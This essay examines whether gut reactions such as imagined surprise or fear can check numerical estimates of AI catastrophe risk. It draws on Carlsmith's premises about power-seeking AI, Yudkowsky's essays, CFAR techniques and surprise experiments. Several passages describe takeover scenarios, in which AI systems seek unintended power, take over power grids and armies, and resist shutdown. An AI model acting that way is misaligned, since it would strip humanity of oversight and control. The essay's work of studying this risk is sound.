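# Using gut reactions to cross-check numerical estimates of AI risk

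## What is being checked, and against what

People who study or write about artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that advanced AI systems will kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. This estimate is informally called p(doom). Some people then do a gut check, comparing the number with how they feel about it or about what it implies. For example, they may feel that 5% is much too low or much too high, or feel queasy about it, and wonder whether to change it. This practice makes sense only if the reaction contains information that the calculation lacks, and it isn't obvious that it does.

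### Where the numbers come from

A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It can't be calculated by counting past cases, because there is no record of many civilizations building advanced AI. One way to measure a credence is to offer a choice of gambles. *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of choosing between $10,000 if a ball lands in a certain square and $10,000 if a die comes up six. A person who prefers the die has a credence below one in six that the ball will land in the square. If a person's choices across many such offers fit no set of probabilities, a bookmaker can sell them a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

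*The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on reasoning in this style, explains that the theorems only require people to act as if they had probabilities and values and were maximizing accordingly, so nobody has to state their probabilities. Some people reject even the starting point, that probability can measure subjective belief. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay by one such critic, quotes defenders of the idea, including one who holds that anyone who wants correct beliefs must apply the laws of probability to them.

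AI risk estimates usually come from one of three methods. The first is direct judgement, where people consider the whole question at once and give a number, such as 10%. Many people do this. The second is a quantitative model. People choose assumptions, such as how fast computing power grows and how long safety research takes, then have a program draw values for them thousands of times and count the share of runs that end badly. The third is to break the catastrophe into the steps that lead to it, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of a well-known report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes this method. Carlsmith (2021) applied it to six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and arrived at about 5% by 2070. The second and third methods both give a model-derived estimate, which is a probability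 calculated from explicit steps or inputs. The inputs themselves are often direct judgements about smaller questions.

A calculated number can surprise the person who supplied the inputs. Suppose Maria thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AI systems able to overpower humanity by 2070. If that happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that some of those systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, and if they do, a 40% chance that people will fail to stop them. Each answer seems reasonable to her. But together they imply a 16% chance that all three happen (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16), and if a friend had asked her for that chance over lunch, she would have said "two or three percent".

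Maria's estimates are inconsistent. To keep the 3% and her first two answers, she has to lower her last answer from 40% to 7.5%, which means believing that people would stop such systems more than nine times in ten. If she believes that, she was careless when she said 40%; otherwise, she was careless when she said 3% at lunch. She can't tell which from the arithmetic alone, but she now knows to reconsider how often people would stop such systems.

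Surprises in the other direction are at least as common, because multiplying many probabilities together tends to give a small number. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an example from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in which five steps at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% each give about one in three. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms relays it, people forget how much they should change their minds about the later steps once the earlier ones have happened. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome and give every step a middling probability, so a long enough list makes any event look improbable. Harms then applies the same method to survival. Without using evidence about any particular year, he gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each year of the next century, which makes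 the chance that AI kills everyone 63%.

The choice of steps can also bias the result even when no single step looks wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's list asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when it could ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's estimates. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies to worries of this kind that refusing to split a claim can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong together. He also wrote an appendix that recasts the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. That seems like the right response to this kind of doubt, because if two reasonable ways of splitting the same event give very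 different products, the result depends partly on how the event was split.

### Why nobody can score the answer

People can check ordinary forecasts against what later happens. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, makes predictions each year, gives each one a probability, and afterwards plots how often the events happened against the probabilities he gave (Econlib, 2017). If his probabilities are good, about 70% of the things he called 70% likely come true. This check only works because he makes many predictions.

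An AI catastrophe happens at most once. Suppose 2070 arrives without one. A forecaster who had said 1% gave that outcome a probability of 99%, and one who had said 5% gave it 95%. The evidence therefore favours the 1% forecaster by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Even over a forecaster who had said 50%, the factor is just under two. A single uneventful 2070 would thus barely separate 1% from 5%, though Carlsmith says he picked the date partly to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. Some of the early steps, such as whether anyone builds the systems at all, will resolve sooner and can be scored, but the problem remains for the later steps, which matter most for the final number.

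If the catastrophe happens, the people scoring the forecasts may not survive it. Betting has a similar problem, because someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. A sceptic could instead pay the pessimist now and be repaid with interest if extinction hasn't happened by the deadline. But the terms would then depend on how much the pessimist wants the money early, as well as on the probability of extinction.

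People fall back on internal checks, which test a number against other things the same person believes or feels. They can imagine that the catastrophe occurs and ask how surprised they would be. They can run a premortem, supposing that the disaster has already happened and explaining how it came about. They can compare the number with a risk they know, such as dying in a car accident, and ask whether the relative sizes seem right. Or they can notice that the number makes them uneasy and try to work out why.

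All of these need a number that refers to a definite outcome and deadline, and p(doom) often doesn't. *Stop talking about p(doom)* reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future, while many people use it to cover nuclear war and climate change as well. A commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* describes people who give a p(doom) of 45% when they seem to put extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50%. A casual listener will take this to mean a 45% chance that everybody dies, so anyone who checks it against their gut is reacting to an event the speaker didn't mean.

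### What a reaction can be about

Someone who winces at an estimate of AI risk may think the probability is wrong. But they may instead accept the probability and be reacting to how terrible the outcome is, or to the thought that anybody would run such a risk. People find it hard to tell these reactions apart in themselves, and only the first is a direct reason to change the estimate.

Harms is answering a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the review, he works through five ways humanity might escape. He puts the chances that each one fails at 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to about 2.6%. He calls this result "insane" but keeps it. He objects that a civilization shouldn't tolerate a roughly one in fifty chance of losing everything, and he urges readers to take jobs in AI alignment (the work of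 getting AI systems to do what people intend). Nothing in his reaction suggests that the 2.6% estimate is too high or too low.

In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader objects to Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The reader points out that this amounts to being 95% confident that there won't be one, and finds that "an awful lot of confidence". This objection is about the probability, so if the reader is right, the number should go up. It's a little odd that the restatement has any force, because both figures express the same credence. But it leads people to question how likely safety is, rather than how likely catastrophe is.

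A probability can feel high because the risk is unacceptable, even when the event is unlikely. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* tells ordinary people that his figure is above 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight would not take off. That's true, but a 1% chance of rain is too low to justify carrying an umbrella. If 1% feels "high" to someone thinking about AI, the feeling may come from what they know about planes and tolerable risk rather than from evidence about AI.

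A one-in-fifty chance that everyone on Earth dies feels nothing like a one-in-fifty chance that a parcel arrives late. The probabilities are the same, so the difference in feeling comes from how bad the outcomes are. This becomes a problem when horror at an outcome influences the estimate of how likely it is.

### Does the number add anything to the feeling?

A more basic worry is that the number may contain nothing besides the gut reaction it is supposed to be checked against. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky accepts the laws of probability but doubts that people follow them any better by making numbers up. His rule is that "numbers should come from numbers." He argues that a fielder does better to catch the ball by trained instinct than to calculate a probability for each landing spot, and that brains have other wordless ways of handling uncertainty that may work better than a clumsy translation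 into words. Someone who turns a faint worry into "one in a thousand" has no reason to expect that the things they label this way will happen one time in a thousand.

Yudkowsky's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the world. Physicists had written papers explaining why it couldn't. At a conference on global catastrophic risks, a speaker argued that there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in the theory, model or calculations, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that, given such a mistake, the collider would destroy the world. Multiplied together, these give a chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky would have let the worry pass if the speaker had put it in words. He objected to the authority the figures gave it, and he suspected the speaker would have produced the same figures no matter what physics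 papers existed. He put the probability of this at 75%, apparently as a joke. If he was right, the figures reflected the speaker's caution and were very little evidence about the collider.

If a direct judgement of "10%" is a feeling written in digits, a gut check only compares the feeling with itself. Agreement shows nothing, and disagreement may only show that the feeling was poorly translated into a number or that the person's mood has changed. A gut check is more informative when the estimate is a product of guessed steps, because it compares several small hunches, combined by arithmetic, with one large hunch about the whole. The gap between Maria's 16% and her "two or three percent" was a difference of this kind.

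Yudkowsky found a gap of this kind in his own judgments. A lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the Large Hadron Collider did. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as solid as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. His level of alarm therefore implied that the collider's risk was below one in a million, while his expected error rate implied that it was above. The outcome is equally bad in both cases, so its badness can't explain the gap. Acceptability might, since somebody would have built the lottery device to end the world. Yudkowsky chose not to fix the inconsistency, and compared a quick fix to scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match. The same warning applies to adjusting a p(doom) until it stops feeling wrong.

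The usual reply is that a stated number can be tested for consistency in a way that a mood can't. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* makes this argument and asks for a defence of Yudkowsky's view that deals with the obvious gains in clarity and in checking several numbers against each other. Someone who gives AI takeover a 20% chance by 2050 and a 15% chance by 2070 has made a mistake, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2070. The mistake would have been much easier to miss if they had said "quite possible" and "fairly unlikely". In his essay, Yudkowsky concedes that putting feelings into numbers may expose inconsistencies, as well as the conjunction fallacy (rating a combination of events as likelier than one of its parts). He adds that finding an inconsistency may not show anyone how to fix it.

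The same post reproduces his later complaint about p(doom), which is partly that people who give the same number may have very different pictures of how AI will go. Most of them have also never been trained in calibration. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Another commenter compares a p(doom) to an average. Two people who both report an average of seven will assume they agree, though the figures behind their averages may not overlap at all.

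The reply is right that catching a contradiction is useful even when it's unclear how to fix it. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a person's credences can be perfectly consistent and all far from the truth. A gut check is also a consistency test, comparing a feeling with a numerical estimate, and it can improve the estimate only when the feeling draws on something the steps behind the estimate left out. That might be a route to disaster that nobody listed, an input that somebody filled in carelessly, or long experience of how plans with many parts tend to turn out. If the feeling comes from the same guesses as the steps, it adds no evidence.

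## Imagining the outcome and asking how surprising it would be

People can look for a feeling that their calculation missed by imagining the catastrophe happening and noticing how surprised they would be. If someone puts AI takeover at 1% but would hardly be surprised by it, their estimate and their reaction conflict. The check assumes that people find unlikely events more surprising than likely ones, which psychologists have tested and found to be true only some of the time.

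### The inner simulator

The check comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. *Murphyjitsu*, a chapter of CFAR's teaching material, describes an "inner simulator", a metaphor for the rough model of the world that people build from experience. This model lets them catch a falling pen without calculating its path, or tell that a friend is upset from the way she walks into a room. It produces feelings and vivid expectations, while deliberate reasoning produces arguments and calculations.

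The "surprise-o-meter" is a way of consulting this model. *Inner Simulator / Surprise-o-meter*, a short LessWrong entry, defines the technique as checking how surprised you'd be by a particular outcome. In one of CFAR's exercises, people imagine buying food for twenty-five party guests and then seeing only ten arrive, or seventy. Most people can tell which would surprise them more without looking up statistics about parties. CFAR suggests that people rate their surprise from one to ten, so that with practice they can tell a three from a five.

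CFAR mainly uses the technique to find weak points in plans. People imagine that their plan has failed, then repair it until failure would shock them. This doesn't involve comparing their surprise with a stated probability, so checking a p(doom) this way requires that extra step.

A forecaster begins by picturing the outcome concretely, because CFAR warns that vague questions get useless answers. If her number refers to an AI takeover by 2070, she might picture a morning in 2061 when several governments discover that AI systems control their power grids and armies, and that nobody can shut the systems down. She notes how surprised she is before she starts arguing with herself about it, then compares that with how surprised she should be if her number is right. She then repeats the exercise for the opposite outcome, picturing the first week of 2071 with people still in charge.

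The details that make the scene easy to imagine also make it narrower than the claim, because she has pictured only one of the many ways a takeover could happen. She may find the morning in 2061 astonishing and still think that a takeover of some kind is fairly likely. Picturing several routes helps, but she can't add up her surprise at each one as she could the probabilities of separate events.

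A bigger problem is that CFAR recommends the inner simulator for situations where a person has plenty of experience, and nobody has experience of an AI takeover. The simulator still produces confident answers in unfamiliar situations. CFAR's example is a driver who slams on the brakes the first time the car skids on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. The inner simulator is also bad with large numbers. CFAR notes that people will donate the same amount to save 8,000 birds from oil spills as to save 800,000. CFAR describes the support for its overall planning technique as strong but anecdotal, with no formal research behind it.

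However, people have experience of some of the steps that might lead to a takeover. They have seen how companies treat warnings about profitable products and how long governments take to reach agreements. The check therefore seems more promising for a single step, such as whether people would manage to stop a dangerous system, than for the whole catastrophe.

### Measuring surprise in coin flips

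To compare a feeling with a number, the forecaster needs to know how surprising a 5% event ought to be. Information theory measures this with surprisal, which is −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit. Each further head in a row halves the probability and adds one bit.

| Heads in a row | Surprisal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 50% |
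| 2 | 2 bits | 25% |
| 3 | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4 bits | 6.3% |
| 5 | 5 bits | 3.1% |
| 6 | 6 bits | 1.6% |
| 8 | 8 bits | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10 bits | 0.1% |

A 5% estimate comes to 4.3 bits, so the catastrophe should be about as surprising as four or five heads in a row. An estimate of 3% corresponds to about five heads, and 0.4% to about eight.

Surprisal is convenient for estimates built from steps, because you can add the bits instead of multiplying the probabilities. Maria's three steps of 80%, 50% and 40% are 0.3, 1 and 1.3 bits, which add up to about 2.6 bits, equivalent to her 16%. Her lunchtime answer of "two or three percent" is between 5.1 and 5.6 bits. So her calculation implies that a takeover should surprise her less than three heads in a row would, while her lunchtime answer implies that it should surprise her more than five heads in a row would.

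Suppose she now imagines the steps separately. It wouldn't surprise her much if somebody built AI systems able to overpower humanity by 2070, which fits 0.3 bits. If such systems existed, it feels like a coin flip to her whether some of them would seek power that nobody meant them to have, which fits one bit. But she'd be astonished if people noticed this and failed to stop them, about as much as if she flipped four heads in a row. Her estimate of 40% for this last step is only 1.3 bits, little more than the surprise of one head. Lowering it to 7.5% would bring her overall estimate back to 3%, and 7.5% is 3.7 bits, which is close to the surprise she feels.

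After the check, she knows which answer to reconsider, but not whether her faith in people's ability to stop such systems is justified. The check works only if she imagines the last step in a world where the first two have already happened. If she pictures today's world, where nobody has built such systems, she'll count her doubts about the earlier steps twice.

Checking the opposite outcome adds little when the estimate is low. The absence of a takeover has a surprisal of 0.25 bits at 16% and 0.04 bits at 3%, a difference nobody can feel. The check is more useful for people with very high estimates. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving should find survival (3.3 bits) slightly more surprising than three heads in a row (3 bits). If they can picture an ordinary morning in 2071 without feeling surprised, they should ask whether they really believe their estimate.

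Coin flips are an imperfect yardstick for surprise because equally probable sequences can differ in how surprising they feel. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2019) compares two records of thirty coin flips, one a jumble of ones and zeros and the other thirty zeros. Both are equally probable, with a surprisal of thirty bits, but only the thirty zeros would make anyone suspicious. The paper argues that people feel surprise when they find a pattern where they expected noise, because a pattern suggests that something else is going on, such as a biased coin. It measures this surprise as the length of the description that the assumed random process would need, minus the length of the shortest description of the result. "Thirty zeros" is a very short description, whereas the jumble has to be written out in full.

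Five heads in a row feels more surprising than heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, though each has a probability of 1 in 32. If a run of heads also feels more surprising than other events that are just as rare, a forecaster looking for the run that feels as surprising as an AI catastrophe will pick one that is too short, and her probability will be too high. She could repeat the comparison with another event, such as drawing the only red ball from a bag of thirty-two. If she gets 6% using the coins and 2% using the bag, her feeling is too imprecise to check an estimate of 3%.

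### Does surprise follow probability?

The best evidence for the check comes from a quiz study by Reisenzein (2000). People answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then saw the correct answers and rated their surprise. The less likely they had thought the correct answer was, the more it surprised them. Maguire and Maguire (2009), in *Investigating the Difference between Surprise and Probability Judgments*, report the correlation as −0.78, which is very strong for two ratings.

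But they also suggest that a quiz is an unusually favourable case. Someone who was sure of a wrong answer has a false belief to correct, and not every unlikely event involves one. The participants were also reacting to answers they had just seen, while someone checking a p(doom) has to predict their reaction to something that hasn't happened.

Teigen and Keren (2003) found a case where surprise did not follow probability. They described a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. Some participants read that a runner called Erik was in a large pack with everyone else. Others read that he was second, behind one leader and far ahead of the rest. According to *Making Sense of Surprise*, by Maguire, Maguire and Keane, people gave Erik an average 14.1% chance of winning from the pack and a 37.4% chance from second place. Yet they rated a win from second place slightly more surprising (4.16 against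 3.96 on a five-point scale), even though its surprisal was only half as large (1.4 bits against 2.8).

Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happens and what people expected. When one runner is clearly ahead, another runner's victory overturns a definite expectation. It is less surprising when the runners are in a pack, because each of them is unlikely to win but one of them must. If this is right, two people who both give AI takeover a 10% chance could react to it very differently. Someone who firmly expects life to carry on much as it does now would be more surprised than someone who has five or six different futures in mind and favours none of them.

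Maguire and colleagues think that surprise comes from the difficulty of making sense of an event. In their first experiment, 84 students rated how likely it was to rain the next day and how surprised they'd be if it did. When they read that "it rains one day a week", they gave rain a 15% chance on average and rated it 2.6 out of 7 for surprise. When they read that high pressure would bring clear, sunny weather, they gave almost the same probability, 16%, but a surprise rating of 5.2. Rain is harder to make sense of after a forecast of sunshine than in a place where it rains once a week.

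The size of this gap depends partly on whom the researchers excluded. Maguire and Maguire left out 23 students who gave rain more than a 20% chance in the once-a-week case, where the right answer is one in seven. These students gave an average of 61%. Including them would have raised the overall average from 15% to about 28%, so some of the low surprise would have gone with a higher stated probability. The researchers suspect that the excluded students judged how well rain fitted the description and reported this as a probability. If more than a quarter of students do this when given a simple frequency, some people probably do it when they estimate the risk from AI. Their direct judgement would then already be a report of imagined surprise, so they would learn nothing new by checking it against imagined surprise.

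The remaining experiments used sixteen short stories. In one story, Anna has a job interview and sets her alarm for seven. In the second experiment, 52 students rated how surprised they'd be by unexpected outcomes in these stories, such as Anna's alarm failing to ring. The average rating was 4.95 out of 7. It dropped to 4.46 when the outcome came with a cause, such as a power cut during the night. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as Anna sleeping well, made no reliable difference.

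People also committed the conjunction fallacy. The researchers gave the same stories to 100 new students, asking some for probabilities and others for surprise ratings. Adding a cause raised the average probability from 15.2% to 24.2% and lowered surprise from 5.07 to 4.21, even though a power cut followed by a silent alarm can't be more likely than a silent alarm alone.

The gut check is weaker when the same story has pushed both the estimate and the gut reaction in the wrong direction. A forecaster who has just read a detailed account of how AI systems might take over may raise her estimate, picture the events in the account, find them unsurprising, and conclude that her gut reaction supports the new number.

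The researchers also used the students' answers to compare probability and contrast as explanations of surprise. Across the stories, surprise had a correlation of −0.52 with probability, a real relationship but much weaker than in the quiz. They measured contrast as the gap between the probability of what people expected and the probability of what happened. Its correlation with surprise was 0.30, in the direction Teigen and Keren predicted, but was not reliable. This is evidence against Teigen and Keren, but it isn't decisive, because sixteen stories with two endings each are too few to rule out a modest effect.

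Someone checking a p(doom) will also be tempted to explain the catastrophe while imagining it, and the evidence on how this affects surprise is mixed. In the third experiment by Maguire and colleagues, students who wrote their own explanation of an unexpected outcome before rating it gave an average surprise rating of 4.84, compared with 5.01 for students who only rated it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But when the researchers gave a third group the most common of these explanations as part of the story, the average fell to 3.97. They concluded that guessing at a cause has little effect on surprise, whereas being told the cause removes the uncertainty about it.

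Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, got a different result. Forty students read nine stories with surprising endings. Half explained each ending before rating how surprising it was, and the other half answered simple comprehension questions instead. The explainers' ratings averaged 4.40, and the others' averaged 5.27. In a second experiment with sixty students, the difference was smaller, 5.09 against 5.56. The results may conflict with the earlier study's because the students in that study who didn't write explanations had no other task. Until somebody settles the question, it seems sensible to note the feeling of surprise before looking for explanations.

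Foster and Keane also varied how familiar the endings were. In one story, Rebecca goes swimming at the beach and then notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Surprise ratings averaged 3.92 for familiar endings and 5.73 for unfamiliar ones. Foster and Keane think this is because people have a ready-made explanation for sunburn. That may be true, but sunburn is also far more common than turquoise skin, and they didn't ask participants for probabilities. So this result is weaker evidence than the alarm clock example that a good explanation can lower surprise without making the event more likely.

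### A catastrophe that everyone has already seen

For decades, films and novels have told stories in which a machine becomes more capable than its makers, hides what it's doing and turns on them. A person asked to imagine an AI takeover already knows a version of this plot, so they don't have to work out how it could happen. If having a ready-made explanation lowers surprise, a takeover will feel less surprising than its probability warrants, and a gut check will lead people to raise low estimates.

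Familiarity with films about robot uprisings may also distort how people compare catastrophes. Few people have seen a film in which thousands of companies each hand a few more decisions to software until nobody can take them back. People may therefore find that outcome more surprising than a robot uprising, even if they would judge it more likely after careful thought.

The stakes of an AI takeover could push surprise in the opposite direction. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman point out that people constantly meet unexpected facts without being surprised, such as the exact number of specks of dust on a desk. They argue that a fact surprises someone only if it's both unexpected and significant to them. Few things would be more significant than the end of human control over the world. A takeover with a 5% chance of happening could therefore feel far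 more surprising than a dull event with the same chance, and a forecaster who treats stronger surprise as a sign of lower probability will make her estimate too low.

Baras and Na'aman write about when surprise is appropriate, which isn't always when people feel it. They complain that psychologists' questionnaires don't make clear whether people should say how surprised they would be or how surprised they ought to be. The distinction also matters for the gut check. A forecaster who asks herself how surprised she would be is predicting her reaction, but if she asks how surprised she should be, she'll go back to her arguments and probably arrive at the number she started with.

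So the familiar plot and the enormous stakes bias the check in opposite directions. The experiments were about weather, runners and alarm clocks, so we can't tell from them which effect would be larger for AI. A forecaster can partly avoid these biases by imagining two outcomes with the same plot and stakes, such as an AI takeover by 2035 and one by 2070. If the earlier date surprises her much more, the difference probably reflects what she believes about the pace of AI progress. If she has given the two dates nearly the same probability, her estimates seem inconsistent with that belief. This comparison tests only the relative sizes of her estimates, and both could still be much too high or much too low.

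### Surprise as a standard of proof

Courts also have to decide how strongly people should believe something that can't be scored. In *Leveraging Surprise*, the law professor Risinger (2018) proposes that jurors gauge their belief by asking themselves how surprised they'd be to learn that they were wrong. He distrusts attempts to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a percentage. He objects in particular to measuring belief by imaginary bets, the method described earlier with the ball and the die. He thinks that such bets produce numbers that seem more precise than they are, that different people give very different numbers, and that many people have little experience of betting.

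He suggests replacing percentages with an ordered list of words, from "mildly surprised" up to "astonished" and "shocked". A juror who thinks something is "probably" true would bet on it but wouldn't be surprised to lose, while one who is sure would be shocked to be wrong. He would like to define each level with a short story that every juror understands, but he admits he doesn't yet have a set of stories that would work.

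The words form a ranking, and Risinger doesn't attach numbers to them because he thinks the law doesn't need any here. That limits the scale's use for checking a p(doom). It could reveal an inconsistency if someone says 1% but would be only mildly surprised by a catastrophe, though it couldn't help anyone choose between 1% and 3%, because they might be "shocked" by a catastrophe at either probability.

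Ginther and Cheng (2018), in *Surprise vs. Probability as a Metric for Proof*, tested this idea with seven versions of a case in which a man called Bob is accused of murdering his friend James. In the weakest version, the DNA on the murder weapon isn't Bob's, and in the strongest, a camera shows him firing the gun. Each of 469 people read one version, said whether Bob was guilty, and rated one of four things from 0 to 100: the probability that he did it, the probability that he didn't, their surprise if he turned out to have done it, or their surprise if he turned out not to have.

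People's ratings of how surprising Bob's innocence would be accounted for 52% of the variation in their verdicts, nearly as much as the 63% for their estimates of the probability of his guilt. Answers to the two questions were also about equally spread out, which eases Risinger's worry that people would use a surprise scale in very different ways. But the case was invented, so there was no fact about whether Bob did it, and the researchers could only compare the answers with people's own verdicts. The result therefore shows that people can report their beliefs as surprise, but not that doing so makes the beliefs more accurate.

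The results depended heavily on whether people rated their surprise at Bob's guilt or at his innocence. In three of the middle versions, people typically put the probability that Bob was innocent at about 50%, yet those rating how surprised they'd be by his guilt typically answered only about 20 out of 100. Surprise at guilt also predicted verdicts less well, accounting for 32% of the variation, and the answers were more spread out. Ginther and Cheng have no explanation for this. Perhaps a murder charge already suggests a story in which the accused did it, so his guilt needs little explanation even when the evidence is weak.

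If AI takeover also comes with a story, a forecaster's sense that "I wouldn't be that surprised if it happened" is weak evidence for a high estimate. She can also ask how surprised she'd be if it didn't happen, which worked well for Bob, but the coin arithmetic shows that this question is little help unless her p(doom) is high.

A follow-up experiment hints that asking about surprise might correct one common mistake. The researchers told 357 people that somebody had smashed car windows at a ballpark, where 85% of the fans wore green and 15% wore blue. A witness said the vandal wore blue, and tests showed that the witness identified colours correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 fans, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 wearing blue and mistake 17 of the 85 wearing green for blue. So the chance that the vandal wore blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. Of the people who gave a probability,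 four in five answered above 50%, and most said 80%, ignoring how few fans wore blue. Other people instead rated how surprised they'd be if the vandal had worn green, and only 57% of them answered above 50 out of 100.

That could mean imagining the other outcome reminded people of all the green shirts. But a surprise rating of 50 out of 100 doesn't necessarily correspond to a probability of 50%, and the authors admit that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. People may just be reluctant to say they'd be very surprised by a stranger's shirt.

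### What doctors can learn from their surprise

Doctors use a similar check when they ask, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" If the answer is no, they consider whether the patient needs palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. This question has a great advantage over the AI version because doctors can later learn whether the patient died within the year.

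Suppose a doctor asks herself, for each of 200 patients, whether she would be surprised if the patient died. She wouldn't be surprised for 50 of them, and 20 of those die. She would be surprised for the other 150, and 10 of those die. Her answers correctly identify 20 of the 30 patients who die, a sensitivity of 67%, and 140 of the 170 who live, a specificity of 82%. She can also convert her reactions into probabilities. When she wouldn't be surprised, the patient has a 40% chance of dying, and when she would be, the chance is about 7%. A hospital could run a statistical model on the same patients to see whether it predicts deaths better than she does.

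In this made-up example, most of the patients whose deaths wouldn't surprise her survive the year. So "I wouldn't be surprised" doesn't have to mean "probably", and she knows what it does mean only because she has the records. Someone who says they wouldn't be surprised by an AI catastrophe has no such records, so their lack of surprise might correspond to a 40% risk or a 4% one.

AI forecasters are closer to jurors in this respect. Risinger notes that an earlier theory of surprise, by the economist G. L. S. Shackle, dealt with business decisions whose results the decision-maker would eventually see. Jurors normally learn nothing more about what happened after giving their verdict. AI forecasters may learn the answer by 2070, but only once, after decades of giving estimates.

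A forecaster could still collect a substitute record by rating, from one to ten, how surprised she imagines she'd be by each of a hundred short-range events, such as a new AI model reaching a certain test score by December or a government passing a certain law by next summer. A year later, she could count how many of the events she rated seven had happened. If one in ten had, she'd know that her sevens mean about 10% for events of that kind. To apply this conversion to an AI takeover, she'd have to assume that her sevens mean the same thing for an event unlike any in her record.

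## Imagining the danger up close and asking how afraid you would be

A forecaster can also imagine the day when dangerous AI systems exist but nobody yet knows whether they will cause a catastrophe, and ask how afraid she would be. If her estimate implies that she should be fairly relaxed, but she expects to be terrified, either the estimate or the fear is wrong. Carlsmith came to think that his own published estimate had failed this test.

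### How 5% became more than 10%

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, can work out what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. His first premise is that building them will become possible and affordable by 2070. Each later premise assumes that the earlier ones have come true.

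| Premise | Credence | Chance that all premises so far hold | The same chance once the systems can be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 21% | 32% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 21% |
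| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| That loss drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The last column leaves out the 65%, which is the same as dividing each figure in the previous column by 0.65. So Carlsmith's numbers implied that once people could build such systems, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

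In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith says that soon after releasing the report, he realized its estimate didn't match how he expected to feel. He imagined facing a machine that beat humans at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines, and expected to be very scared, "more than 8% scared". By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

His note announcing the change gives only the new total, but the table limits what could have changed. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the other five would have brought the total to only 7.9%. So unless he was allowing much more for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, he must have become more pessimistic about what happens after people can build the systems, which is the part of the estimate that the imagined encounter tests.

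The shorter version of the argument in his appendix couldn't have revealed this. Its three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also multiply to about 5%, partly because he had tried to make the two versions agree. But the last two premises multiply to 7%, which implied that he'd be 93% confident of safety once the systems arrived.

This is one person's account of why he changed his mind, and other explanations are possible. Nate Soares told Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares also worried that it might be more natural to treat catastrophe as having several possible causes than as a chain of steps. Carlsmith allows that he may have received worrying evidence in the meantime, though he seems more inclined to think he was just wrong.

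Carlsmith was not the only one to arrive at a low figure. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to the same premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Their agreement could mean that the risk really is that low, but it could also mean that anyone who estimates these probabilities while the systems are still hypothetical will choose numbers that are too reassuring.

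### How much more worried you can expect to become

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith generalizes from his own mistake. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that a future model, which he calls GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She'd put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).

But suppose someone asks her years earlier, before GPT-6 exists. She guesses that her estimate would be 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, because she can't yet feel what encountering it would be like. Her overall estimate is then 18% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%). She and her later self agree about how likely GPT-6 is to be scary smart, so their estimates differ only because she misjudged how she would react to it.

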